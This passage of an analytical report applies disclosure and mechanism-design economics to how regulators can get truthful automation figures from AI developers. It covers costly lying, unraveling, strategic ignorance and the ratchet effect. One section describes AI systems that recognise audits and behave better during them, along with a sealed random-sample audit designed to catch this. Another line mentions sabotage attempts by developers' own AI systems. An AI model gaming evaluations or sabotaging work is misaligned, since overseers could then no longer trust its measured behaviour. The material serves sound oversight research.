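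AI developers also want to avoid accidents, so their aims probably overlap partly with the regulator's. Broad answers might therefore be believable without audits. But a regulator that cannot check the answers should not ask for a percentage to one decimal place, because the precise figures it received would be no more informative than a choice between "mostly people" and "mostly AI".

### Lies that cost something to tell

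Most false reports take effort to sustain. A developer that wants to understate its automation may have to reclassify thousands of compute jobs, keep a second set of records and rely on its staff to stay quiet, and these steps get harder as the gap between reported and actual automation widens. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) places such cases between cheap talk and models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In Kartik's earlier *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003), the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk as misreporting becomes easier.

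When lying has a cost, almost every developer still shifts its report in the favourable direction, and those nearest the favourable end all give the same report. Suppose that duties cost a developer $1 million per reported percentage point of automation, and that hiding some number of points costs it $50,000 times the square of that number. The developer does best by hiding 10 points, which saves $10 million and costs $5 million. Hiding 20 points would save $20 million but also cost $20 million. A developer at 65% therefore reports 55%, one at 40% reports 30%, and every developer at 10% or less reports zero, the lowest possible figure.

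A regulator that knows all this can recover the true share by adding 10 percentage points to every report above zero. The shading doesn't mislead the regulator, yet each of these developers has spent $5 million on it. No developer can stop shading on its own, because the regulator would read an honest report of 40% as 50%. The regulator can also recover the expected duties by adding a flat $10 million to each bill. For reports of zero, it knows only that the true share is no more than 10%.

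The correction works only if every developer shades by the same amount. If one developer can hide its automation at half the cost, it hides 20 points instead of 10, and a report of 45% could come from a true share of 55% or 65%. Firms differ in this way in the pollution model of Evans and colleagues, because audits find more of some firms' emissions than of others'. The regulator knows how these differences are spread across firms but not which firm is which, so it can estimate average shading but cannot correct a single report. An average may be enough for regulating thousands of factories, but with half a dozen AI developers, the regulator needs to know how much each one shades.

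A threshold is worse because it leads developers with different true shares to file the same report. In the earlier example, reports above 50% trigger a pause costing $60 million. With the same costs of hiding and no audits, every developer with a true share between 50% and 84% reports exactly 50%, because hiding even 34 points costs about $58 million. A developer at 90% reports honestly because hiding the excess would cost more than the pause. No formula can distinguish the developer at 52% from the one at 80%. The regulator could infer from a cluster of reports at exactly 50% that some developers were shading, but not which ones.

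The regulator can therefore correct reported figures more easily when duties rise gradually with the reported share. But not all safety measures can be scaled this way, and a small fraction of a pause would probably achieve little. Developers may also shade their reports more if they expect today's figures to bring stricter duties later.

### Two designs for AI rules

Two papers from 2026 apply this kind of theory to AI companies. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask which requirements a regulator can enforce through incentives alone when it sees only a limited sample of a system's behaviour. They look for a rule that keeps every non-compliant provider out of the market and lets every compliant one in.

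In their scheme, a provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a list. The licence sets how much the provider may earn, depending on how its system performs on the regulator's sample. One version works like a series of bets. The earnings limit starts at the size of the fee, and the regulator multiplies it by a number above 1 when a test result beats the required standard and by a number below 1 when it falls short. If the system's true average is below the standard, the provider cannot expect to win back its fee, however it bets, so it does better to stay out. A provider whose system meets the standard can expect a profit once the sample is large enough.

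Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if the set of failing systems includes its own boundary and any random mixture of failing systems also fails. Suppose a rule requires a score of at least 70 on each of two tests. One model scores 90 and 60, and another scores 60 and 90, so both fail. A provider that sends half its traffic to each averages 75 on both tests and passes without improving either model. The regulator could tighten the rule to exclude such mixtures, but that would also exclude an honest provider whose single model scores 75 on both tests, because both providers would produce the same evidence.

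Checklists therefore tend to fail this condition, even when the regulator could enforce each item separately. Rules about averages satisfy it, such as a limit on the average automated share of all research compute. A separate limit for each research team would not, because a developer could automate one team heavily in January and another in February while keeping both teams' two-month averages under the limit.

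They tried the scheme on simulated data and on a standard set of bird photographs, in which most waterbirds appear against water and a carelessly trained model learns to recognise the background. The regulator set an entry fee of 15 and capped earnings at 250. The licence of a model trained to avoid this shortcut grew to the cap, while the model that relied on the background never recovered its fee. These results confirm that the method can tell two such models apart, but they do not test how a company would behave.

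The results assume that providers know how good their systems are and respond to expected profit. They also assume that the regulator can draw a fair sample and control what a provider earns. Controlling earnings is a serious problem for research automation, since a developer benefits from its own AI researchers whether or not it sells access to them. Singh and colleagues note that penalties could replace licences, which would bring back the limits on fines.

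*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) deals with false declarations more directly. A company declares the mix of situations in which its AI system will work, and auditors test the system on that mix. If the system does badly on legal questions, the company has a reason to declare very few of them. To discourage this, the regulator later charges a penalty proportional to the squared differences between the declared mix and the system's actual traffic. This penalty is a scoring rule, meaning that a true declaration gives the lowest expected penalty.

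No finite penalty makes the company completely honest. The gain from shifting a declaration slightly is proportional to the shift, while the penalty grows with its square, so a small enough lie usually benefits the company. The penalty does limit how much failure a company can hide. In 500 simulated cases, deVadoss found that 46% of the systems that should have failed won certification when there was no penalty. With a penalty weight of ten times the value of certification, 0.2% did, the same as under honest declarations.

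The method is weakest near the pause threshold, where a small misstatement can be enough to avoid a pause. Suppose a developer declares how its compute is split between AI agents and people, and the regulator sets the penalty at $750 million times the sum of the squared differences between the declared and actual shares. Claiming that agents use 45% when they use 65% then costs $60 million, enough to cancel the gain from avoiding the pause. But a developer at 51% can claim 50% for $150,000. In the simulations, the multiplier needed to make honesty the best choice was typically 1.33 times the value of certification, but in one case it was 939 times.

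deVadoss also describes a separate mechanism for AI systems that recognise a test and behave better during it. Before the system starts work, the auditor secretly chooses a random sample of its future real tasks and publishes an encrypted record, so nobody can alter the sample or see it until the work is done. In the calculations, a system that failed 6% of its tasks, against a limit of 5%, passed an ordinary audit 74% of the time if it recognised every test and cut its failures by 60% on them. It passed the sealed audit 0.2% of the time. Scoring the evaluators who certified the system against the sealed results would also give them a reason to state its true failure rate.

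All of these numbers come from simulations and formulas, with no real AI system involved. The design also requires someone outside the company, such as a cloud provider, to observe the actual traffic. For research automation, that observer would need access to a developer's internal compute logs, which are much more sensitive than customer traffic.

As deVadoss acknowledges, two attacks remain unanswered. First, a company that controls how people judge the sealed tasks can corrupt the results despite the sealing. An AI developer would have that control if its own staff decided which research jobs counted as autonomous. Second, a system's behaviour can change the mix of work it later receives, and the company is then penalised for a change it did not declare but may have caused. This would happen all the time in AI research, because agents that finish one set of experiments help decide what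 the company tries next. A declaration that was true in January could be wrong by June without anyone having lied.

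## Voluntary disclosure and the choice not to measure

In the models so far, the developer must report a figure, whether true or false. Without that requirement, it can choose which figures to publish and which to collect. According to a well-known argument in economics, the choice of what to publish hardly matters, because firms with good news will prove it and everyone can then guess what the silent firms are hiding.

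### Why silence can give a firm away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If a box has no label, they conclude that it is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

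Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman or regulated firm that can conceal data but not falsify it. The buyer or regulator responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is unfavourable.

Suppose five AI developers have automated 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of their research. The regulator knows these five figures but not which developer has which. Each developer can prove its own share at no cost, and its duties grow with the regulator's estimate of that share. If all five stay silent, the regulator estimates 50% for each, so the developers at 10% and 30% prove their shares. The remaining three average 70%, so the developer at 50% does the same. The last two average 80%, so the developer at 70% also proves its share. Only the developer at 90% is still silent, and the regulator can infer its share. Economists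 call this unraveling.

Full voluntary disclosure requires that the developer can prove the facts at no cost, that the audience draws the worst conclusion from silence, and that everyone knows the developer has the facts. Dranove and Jin (2010) give a longer list of assumptions in their survey of the research, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, and observe that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many real markets.

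Some facts are easier to prove than others. In Grossman's example, a doctor can document a medical degree and the number of malpractice suits, but cannot prove that he or she is the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody has defined "best". Similarly, a developer could prove its capital share from audited accounts, but not that its researchers "remain in control" of its AI agents.

Disclosure can also be selective because there are more facts than a regulator has time to review. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few pieces of data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always presents the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes that every omitted item is no better than the worst item shown. If a regulator has time for only three of the fourteen metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose, it should expect the developer to present the three that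 look most favourable, and it can do better by choosing the three itself.

Audiences are often less sceptical than the theory requires. Dranove and Jin cite research in which buyers do not know that ratings exist, do not understand them or infer nothing from their absence. Restaurants, for instance, have usually not posted their hygiene reports until the law required it. A regulator with expert staff ought to interpret silence better than diners do, though economists have had to use laboratory experiments to find out how people interpret it. A regulator may also need evidence before it can impose a duty, and a court might not accept silence as evidence.

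The audience also has to know roughly what range of figures is possible. Dranove and Jin use this condition to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publish the long-term harm of its product, even if its own cigarettes were less harmful than others. The news would have hurt demand for all cigarettes. If a government believes that AI developers have automated about 10% of their research, a developer that proves it has automated 30% makes trouble for itself and its competitors, even if it is the least automated of them.

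### Costly proof and missing evidence

Proof can cost money or reveal secrets. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's Stanford lecture notes, presents Verrecchia's 1983 model of this problem, in which firms disclose their news only if it is good enough to justify the cost.

Suppose a developer's share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the developer pays $1 million in duties for each percentage point in the regulator's estimate. Proving the share costs $15 million, mostly because competitors learn how the developer divides its compute. Developers below 70% then prove their shares, while those above 70% stay silent and the regulator estimates their shares at 85%. A developer at exactly 70% pays $85 million whether it proves its share ($70 million in duties plus $15 million for the proof) or stays silent. Each extra $1 million in the cost of proof lowers the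 cut-off by two points, so no developer proves its share once proof costs $50 million.

The regulator's estimates are right on average whether or not anyone discloses, so developers as a group gain nothing from the $15 million that each discloser spends. Smith points out that firms in this position would rather commit never to disclose. According to Dranove and Jin, Jovanovic showed in 1982 that when cost is the only reason for silence, a law that forces disclosure is wasteful. That conclusion fits research automation poorly, because a government can prepare for a change it knows about. Some of the cost may also be avoidable. If a confidential report to the regulator cut it to $5 million, developers up to 90% would come forward.

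Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even news that would not help competitors. In Dye's model, which Jung and Kwon (1988) also used, the audience cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no evidence, and managers with no evidence cannot prove that they have none.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 developers hold evidence of their automated share, that proving it is free, and that shares are again spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The 40 developers without evidence have an average share of 50%. If every developer with evidence and a share above 61.3% keeps quiet, about 23 more join the silent group, with an average of 80.6%. The whole silent group of 63 then averages 61.3%, so the regulator uses that estimate for each of them. A developer with evidence of a 55% share gains by proving it, while one with evidence of a 95% share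 saves $34 million in duties by keeping quiet. Developers without evidence are hiding nothing but face higher duties on average, because the regulator estimates their share at 61.3% when their true average is 50%.

If u is the fraction of developers without evidence, the cut-off in this example is 100/(1 + √u) per cent, which is also the regulator's estimate for a silent developer. The table gives the results for other values of u.

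| Developers that hold evidence | Those with evidence stay silent above | Silent developers that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 16% |
| 60% | 61% | 37% |
| 90% | 76% | 68% |
| 99% | 91% | 90% |

Silence protects highly automated developers most when many other developers have no evidence to disclose. It still gives some protection when only one developer in a hundred has none, since the regulator then treats a silent developer at 99% automation as if it were at 91%. The regulator can reduce this protection by learning which developers have evidence. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether a firm has received information.

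A developer with a low figure may have its own reason not to disclose it. Dranove and Jin describe work by Grubb on sellers who do well today but fear that if they start disclosing, they will have to continue when their results get worse. An AI developer that publishes a share of 20% this year can expect questions if it publishes nothing next year, and it probably thinks the share will rise.

### Claims of faster research

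Governments would most like to know how much faster AI has made a developer's research, but unraveling is least likely to work for this figure because no standard of proof exists for it. Toner and colleagues note that one study found AI tools slowed software developers down in some cases, which is a reason to be careful with estimates based on impressions.

The examples that become public are likely to be flattering. Toner and colleagues quote an Anthropic publication in which security engineers resolve problems three times as fast with the company's coding tool, but these problems usually take 10 to 15 minutes of manual scanning. A researcher at their workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken the researcher hours. Both statements may be true, but like the data that Milgrom's salesman picks out, they are weak evidence about the average task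 and weaker evidence about the pace of a whole research programme.

Developers also benefit when investors and potential hires think they are moving fast. In the example of five developers, everyone agreed that a low figure was good news, so the developer with the lowest figure disclosed first. If regulators prefer low figures and investors prefer high ones, it is unclear who would disclose first. Smith's notes describe a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which very good news may lead an outside party to take an action that harms the firm. In some equilibria, firms disclose only middling values.

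For research speed, this could mean that a developer whose research has become 1.5 times as fast advertises it, while one whose research is four times as fast says nothing for fear of regulation. A developer with no speedup also says nothing. The regulator then cannot treat silence as a sign of rapid automation, because developers with no speedup are silent too. It also cannot treat an impressive claim as an admission, since the claim may be marketing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues quote several such public statements, including Alphabet's figure that AI generates 50% of new code at Google and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that some very strong engineers now hand over almost all their coding to AI. Neither can be converted into a rate of research progress.

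### The advantage of not knowing

In Dye's model, a firm lacks evidence by chance, but a developer can decide not to collect any. Economists call this strategic ignorance, and a law that requires firms to disclose what they know can encourage it. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish all the findings.

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) examines testing and disclosure together, and its logic is easiest to see when testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, a developer that measures its share can publish a low result and withhold a high one, so measuring can only help it. Knowing this, the regulator assumes that every developer has measured, and unraveling follows. If the law instead requires developers to publish whatever they measure, a silent developer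 that obeys the law must have measured nothing, so the regulator has to estimate its share at the average. Developers that expect an average result then no longer gain by measuring, and those that expect a bad one would rather not measure.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, added the cost of testing. In their model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes, and the cost differs between firms. Under voluntary disclosure, firms publish good results and keep bad ones to themselves. Buyers think only somewhat worse of silent firms, because some of them never tested. More firms test under this rule than under a duty to disclose, because they can withhold a bad result.

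In the running example, if developers may stay silent, a developer that measures has about a 61% chance of finding a share below the regulator's estimate of 61.3%, and publishing it then saves the developer about $31 million on average. Measuring is therefore worth $18.8 million. If 60 developers in every 100 can measure for less than that, those 60 measure and 37 of them publish the result. If developers must publish what they measure, a developer's duties cost $50 million on average whether or not it measures. Measuring is then worth nothing, so nobody measures and the regulator gets no figures.

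In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms still gain something from testing under a duty to disclose, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. If 50 of every 100 AI developers would track their compute anyway to control costs, the duty produces 50 published figures instead of 37, including the high ones that the regulator most needs. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. The duty probably discourages measurement least for figures that developers already collect, such as compute spending, and most for figures that they would collect only for the regulator, such as a count of sabotage attempts by their own AI systems.

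Economists have disagreed about how well a duty to disclose works. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that the duty is desirable when the seller holds the information, and that only buyers may need to be allowed to stay silent. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* argues that this result depends on sellers and buyers knowing equally little before anyone investigates. When owners already know more about what they own, a duty to disclose no longer gives the ideal outcome. AI developers are in that position because their managers see what the staff do all day, so a developer that suspects a high share of its research is automated has the most reason not to confirm it. Polinsky and Shavell add in a footnote that if firms have different suspicions about their own products, buyers should assume that an untested product is riskier than average,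 even when the law requires firms to publish every test.

### When only knowing lies are punishable

Strategic ignorance is especially attractive when the law punishes a false report only if the developer knew it was false. The developer in the earlier example must pause, at a cost of $60 million, if its automated share is above 50%. Suppose it has not measured its share, and a proper measurement would cost $2 million. From what its managers have seen, there is a two-thirds chance that the share is 65% and a one-third chance that it is 45%. The regulator audits 30% of low reports, audits detect 80% of false figures, and a developer found to have knowingly filed one loses $300 million.

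If the developer has not measured the automated share of its research, it can file an honest-sounding estimate of 45%. An auditor who then finds 65% can order the pause but cannot impose a penalty.

| What the developer does | Cost of measuring | Expected cost of pauses and penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures, then reports the truth | $2 million | $40 million | $42 million |
| Measures, then reports 45% whatever the result | $2 million | $48 million | $50 million |
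| Does not measure, and reports an estimate of 45% | Nothing | $9.6 million | $9.6 million |

The penalty makes honest reporting cheaper than lying for a developer that knows its share, but not measuring is far cheaper than either. Raising the penalty to $3 billion changes only the middle row. Even if the regulator audited every low report, a developer that had not measured would expect to lose only $32 million, less than the $42 million it would cost to measure and report honestly.

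In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017) found a similar trade-off for a firm that decides how much to learn about its product. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also leads the firm to gather less information, and the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting. They also found that heavier fines and more frequent detection can reinforce each other, whereas in the simple audit condition one substitutes for the other. The effect of an AI reporting law therefore depends a good deal on whether the offence covers careless estimates as well as deliberate lies.

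### Making developers measure

The most direct remedy is a duty to measure. In the example, a $33 million penalty for not measuring would make measuring and telling the truth the cheapest course. The duty would also be fairly easy to enforce, because an auditor would only have to ask for the file, not prove what anyone knew. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a government able to regulate testing perfectly should require firms to test and to disclose the results.

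Government rules on testing are far from perfect. Polinsky and Shavell describe American rules that require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire but not for toxic smoke. Regulators also do not know what a test costs each firm, so they may require one that is not worth its cost. For AI developers, the cost varies widely by metric. Having to measure capital share would be a modest burden, but having to study retrospectively how well human oversight caught errors could be a large one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect those studies to take the most effort.

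A firm that must measure can still choose a convenient method. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller who privately chooses a test, may get no usable result, and can always claim to have got none. The seller tends to favour accurate and reliable tests, but gains nothing from detail about good results and often chooses a pass-or-fail test with a threshold that is too low.

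In the earlier example of 100 developers, suppose the 60 that can obtain evidence could get a certificate that their share is below a level they choose. They would choose 61.3%. The regulator would then know only that the 37 certified developers average 31% and that the rest average 61%. An exact measurement would be no better for the developers on average, so they would choose the cheaper certificate. If the regulator accepted only certificates for shares below 40%, 24 developers would qualify, with an average share of 20%, and the other 76 would average 59%. The regulator's estimates would then be more accurate overall, which is why DeMarzo and colleagues favour minimum standards.

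Requiring a very precise measure can reduce how much is disclosed. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, found that a profit-maximising certifier produces the situation Dye described, in which some sellers have evidence and the rest do not. A regulator that wants the market to know as much as possible prefers a less precise test, because more sellers then get certified and unraveling can bring out their results. A rough measure of compute use that every developer can afford may therefore reveal more than an exact one that only two can manage. Whatever the measure, developers may neglect what it leaves out. Dranove and Jin cite research in which forced disclosure of one aspect of quality led firms to invest in that aspect and cut back on others.

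A lighter alternative is to require developers to keep raw records, such as logs of which compute jobs AI agents started and who approved them, without telling them what to calculate. This is more practical for AI research than for most work because, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues observe, AI systems generate extensive logs and other intermediate outputs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. If records raised the fraction of developers with evidence from 60% to 99%, and everyone knew it, the cut-off for silence in Dye's example would rise from 61% to 91%. Records also help an auditor reconstruct a figure that the developer never calculated. However, storage costs money, and a detailed account of a company's research kept in one place could be stolen. Staff may also avoid writing down anything awkward.

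The third option is to treat a missing figure as the worst possible one. The pause would apply to any developer that could not show a share of 50% or less. Townsend's contract also implies this default. The developer in the example would then lose $60 million for certain if it did not measure, and an expected $40 million plus the cost of measuring if it did. It would measure if measuring cost less than $20 million. This rule makes Milgrom's extreme scepticism a legal requirement, and the regulator does not have to find out what the developer knew.

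The rule is hard on developers for which measurement is expensive. A developer that would have to spend $25 million on measurement would accept the pause instead, even though there is a one-in-three chance that its share is 45% and no pause is necessary. Where duties rise by $1 million for each percentage point, a developer with no evidence and an average share would pay $100 million instead of $50 million. A regulator that saw this happen to an honest company would be tempted to make an exception, and developers that were merely reluctant to measure would then ask for the same treatment. The rule also gives developers a strong reason to find the easiest method that yields "50% or less", so it is only as good as the test for meeting it.

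Polinsky and Shavell also considered liability as a way to give firms a reason to test. If a firm must pay for all the harm it causes, however careful it was, buyers no longer need to know the risk and the firm has a reason of its own to learn it. In their model, voluntary and mandatory disclosure then have the same results. This requires that the firm be able to pay, which is doubtful for the worst accidents AI research could cause. If firms must pay only when they were careless, those in the model take the required care, never have to pay, and have as much reason to hide bad results as before.

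### Ignorance or difficulty

There is little public evidence that AI developers avoid measurements on purpose. The closest case is the planned compute check that was dropped from the independent assessment Pistillo and colleagues describe, but its omission does not establish a motive. Assessors can run out of time, or the data can be in the wrong form. A developer might also skip a measurement through negligence or to save money, both of which Chan, Padarath and colleagues give as reasons companies might forgo oversight of their AI systems.

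Some of the gaps exist because research automation is hard to measure. Toner and colleagues found little research on what activities make up AI research, and they did not try to separate tasks where AI helps a person from tasks where it replaces one, because real workflows mix the two. According to Chan, Padarath and colleagues, benchmarks mostly test software engineering and largely leave out the choice of research ideas, and gains on a benchmark may not carry over to everyday work. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it does not know how much faster its research has become.

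A developer's claim not to know how it spent its compute is harder to believe than a claim not to know its research speed. Smith similarly argues that Dye's model may suit drug trials, where outsiders cannot tell when results have arrived, but is less convincing for earnings forecasts, because a firm could hardly lack any worthwhile information about its own earnings. Compute spending is like earnings in this respect. Research speed is more like drug trial results, with the added problem that there is no agreed way to measure it. The last column of the table on silence gives rough estimates of the difference this makes. If 30% of developers have a figure, about one silent developer in six is hiding it, compared with nine in ten if 99% have it.

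A regulator should be more suspicious if a developer stopped collecting a figure just after it rose, or if managers still use the figure to plan budgets. It can also ask the developer directly whether it has the figure. Polinsky and Shavell point out that private auditors may be unable to discover whether a firm has information, but a government can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. A reporting form could require a named executive to state, for each missing figure, whether the company never collected it, stopped collecting it, or has it and wants to keep it confidential. A developer that really cannot measure something loses little by saying so. One that has the figure would have to lie knowingly to hide that fact, and would then face the penalties for doing so.

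## Repeated reports and the ratchet effect

A developer that reports every year or every quarter has another reason to shade its figures, because the regulator can use them to set future duties. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The classic case is Arrow's factories, which hid their capacity from the planner.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described the practice of basing future targets partly on current performance as almost universal in economic planning. Suppose a factory earns $10 for every unit above its target, and the planner raises all later targets by half a unit for each extra unit. Producing 100 extra units earns the factory $1,000 this year and costs it $500 in every later year. The losses cancel the bonus after two years, and from then on the factory is worse off for having worked hard. Evans, Levine and colleagues (2011), in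 *Delegation to Independent Regulators and the Ratchet Effect*, cite research by Litwack indicating that the ratchet effect, combined with the costs of coordination, may have significantly damaged Soviet productivity. The effect also occurs in market economies. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, mention garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

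Weitzman's factories produce less, but a developer can continue its research unchanged and understate the figure it reports. It could also change the research to keep its duties low. A safety regulator might welcome slower automation, but not a shift of work into categories the report does not cover.

### Two years of reports

In the running example, a developer whose true share is 65% pays $60 million this year if it reports truthfully. Suppose the regulator also responds to a high report by adding duties that cost the developer $100 million next year. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today (a discount factor of 0.9), shading now saves the developer $60 million + 0.9 × $100 million = $150 million. The condition p × q × F ≥ G becomes p × $240 million ≥ $150 million, so the minimum audit probability rises from 0.25 to 0.625. If auditors found shading only half the time, the regulator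 would have to audit every low report.

The calculation holds the developer's loss when caught at $300 million. But an audit that finds the shading also reveals the true share, so the regulator could impose next year's duties anyway. That would raise F to $390 million and lower the minimum p to 0.48. A reporting law can get this benefit simply by stating that later duties follow the audited figure.

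If developers believed that the regulator would ignore this year's report next year, p could go back to 0.25. But a promise to ignore it is hard to believe, because by next year the regulator will know that the share is 65% and will presumably think the extra duties would make people safer.

Weitzman assumed that the planner announces how it will revise its targets and sticks to it. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole 1983, published as a journal article in 1985) drops this assumption. Its planner deals with a firm for two periods and chooses the reward scheme it prefers in each. A productive firm can hide its productivity by producing as little as an unproductive one. It loses some reward in the first period but gains in the second, because the planner underestimates its productivity. Productive firms always hide if the loss is small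 enough, never hide if it is large enough, and hide some of the time in between. The more of them hide, the more the planner suspects every low producer, which reduces the gain from hiding.

The same thing can happen with automation reports. Suppose half of all developers have true shares above 50%. The regulator sets next year's duties before it finishes its audits, and it charges every developer that reports a low share $100 million times the probability that its true share is above 50%. Underreporting costs a developer p × $240 million in audit risk and saves it $60 million by avoiding the pause.

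| Audit probability | Highly automated developers that shade | Next year's extra duties for each low reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.44 | All | $50 million |
| 0.50 | Half | $33 million |
| 0.55 | A quarter | $20 million |
| 0.625 or more | None | Nothing |

The last column is what honest developers with little automation pay because the regulator suspects them too.

### Generous first offers

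Freixas and colleagues found that a planner often does best by paying more in the first period than it would in a one-off deal, because a bigger reward makes hiding more costly. With p at 0.25, shading its report costs a developer $60 million on average, while a truthful report brings duties next year with a present cost of $90 million. To offset that difference, the regulator would have to cancel this year's pause and also give the developer something worth $30 million, perhaps subsidised compute.

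A developer at 45% might then claim 65%, collect the $30 million, and move its automated research abroad before next year's duties take effect. The Royal Swedish Academy's Nobel Prize survey of Tirole's work calls this "take the money and run". The regulator did not need to check high reports in the one-year example, but now it has to check them too. It could hold back the $30 million until the developer had met next year's duties, but then the developer would have to trust the regulator to pay.

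Laffont and Tirole modelled this difficulty with a firm that carries out the same project twice for a regulator. The cost depends on the firm's efficiency, which only the firm knows, and on its manager's effort, which the regulator cannot see. The regulator observes the cost and pays accordingly. If the regulator could commit to both contracts in advance, its best policy would be to offer the same contract in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first. If it cannot, no first-period contract leads every type of firm to reveal its efficiency.

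The proof assumes that firms' first-period contract choices reveal their efficiency, and derives a contradiction. Once the regulator knows a firm's efficiency, it leaves the firm no profit in the second period. Let m be the change in a firm's first-period profit, per dollar of difference in efficiency, if it takes the contract meant for a slightly less efficient firm. The regulator will then overestimate the firm's costs and leave it a second-period profit of $1 per dollar of difference, worth δ today, where δ is the discount factor. To deter this, the regulator needs m + δ ≤ 0. The firm could instead take the contract meant for a slightly more efficient firm, which changes its first-period profit by −m. It loses nothing in the second period, because it would have earned nothing then and can quit. To deter this, the regulator needs m ≥ 0. With δ = 0.9, m would have to be both at most −0.9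 and at least 0, which is impossible.

Different types of firm therefore have to choose the same cost. Laffont and Tirole found that when the regulator is already fairly sure how efficient firms are, its best simple policy is a single target for all of them. Firms can sometimes sort themselves into groups, but the groups' costs must be some minimum distance apart, and that distance grows with δ. When reports are frequent, δ is close to 1, so a few widely spaced bands may be the most detail a regulator can expect developers to report honestly.

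The theorem depends on the firm's freedom to quit. A contractor can refuse next year's contract, but a developer cannot refuse a legal duty and stay in business in the same country. Without that freedom, developers might all shade their reports by a similar amount, and the regulator could correct for it as in the earlier example of costly lies. But a developer can partly quit by moving some research abroad or by staying just below the size at which the law applies.

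### Quarterly reports on fast-changing research

Anthropic's figure for AI-led research rose steeply between February and August 2026. This gives regulators good reason to extrapolate from reported figures, so developers have more to gain by shading them.

Suppose a developer's share rises by 10 points a quarter. The regulator forecasts next quarter's share by adding the latest rise to the latest report, and charges $1 million for each point of the forecast. After true reports of 55% and 65%, the forecast is 75%. If the developer reports 60% instead of 65%, the forecast is 65%. The developer saves $10 million by hiding 5 points, because doing so lowers both the level and the apparent trend. A true report of 75% the next quarter would then look like a rise of 15 points, so the forecast would be 90% instead of 85%, and the developer would pay an extra $5 million unless it underreported again.

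Fast change also makes old reports less useful, which weakens the ratchet. Suppose a high report does not avoid any later pause but adds $30 million of duties next quarter, an amount that shrinks each quarter as the regulator relies less on the old figure. If the regulator drops the report after one quarter, shading saves $90 million, including $60 million from avoiding this quarter's pause, and the audit rate p must be at least 0.375. If the added duties halve each quarter, p must be at least 0.5. If they shrink by only a fifth, p must be at least 0.875, and if they shrink by less than a sixth, no audit rate is high enough.

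How quickly a report loses its value depends on how the regulator uses it. A report that 65% of a developer's research is automated may be out of date within three months, but a report that the share has passed 50% will probably stay true. The ratchet effect should therefore be weak for duties that follow the current share and strong for duties that begin at a threshold and never end.

Evidence on the ratchet effect in employment is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments, but competition between employers nearly eliminated them. *The Ratchet Effect*, an analysis of nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, found that companies do raise targets after good performance. But managers who had done well found their next targets easier to meet, the opposite of what the ratchet effect predicts,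 and this pattern was clearer where long-term commitments were more credible. Companies need to keep good managers from leaving, which gives them a reason to limit target increases that regulators mostly lack.

### Fixed terms

The regulator could fix a developer's duties for several years. Price regulators often do something similar, capping a utility's price until the next review and letting it keep whatever it saves by cutting costs. According to the Academy's survey, the utility has a strong incentive to cut costs if it believes the cap will last. That incentive vanishes if it expects a tighter cap as soon as its costs fall.

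A fixed term moves the problem to the end of the term. Conversable Economist's *The Nobel Prize to Jean Tirole* (2014) explains that when the cap comes up for renewal, the utility has reason to persuade the regulator that its costs are high. Under a three-year term, the AI regulator could audit with probability 0.25 in the first two years and 0.625 in the third. But this works only if the law bars the regulator from using the earlier reports at the end-of-term review. Otherwise, a developer that reported 65% in the first year could hardly claim 45% in the third, so it would start underreporting in the first.

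The main drawback is that the regulator has to keep applying a rule it knows is out of date. This causes trouble even in industries that change more slowly than AI. *A Sequential Mechanism for Direct Price Regulation* describes how a utility is certain to lose money under a price fixed between reviews when inflation outruns the cost savings it can sensibly make. A three-year rule that a regulator wrote in February 2026 for companies whose AI led 1% of research would have been badly out of date by August.

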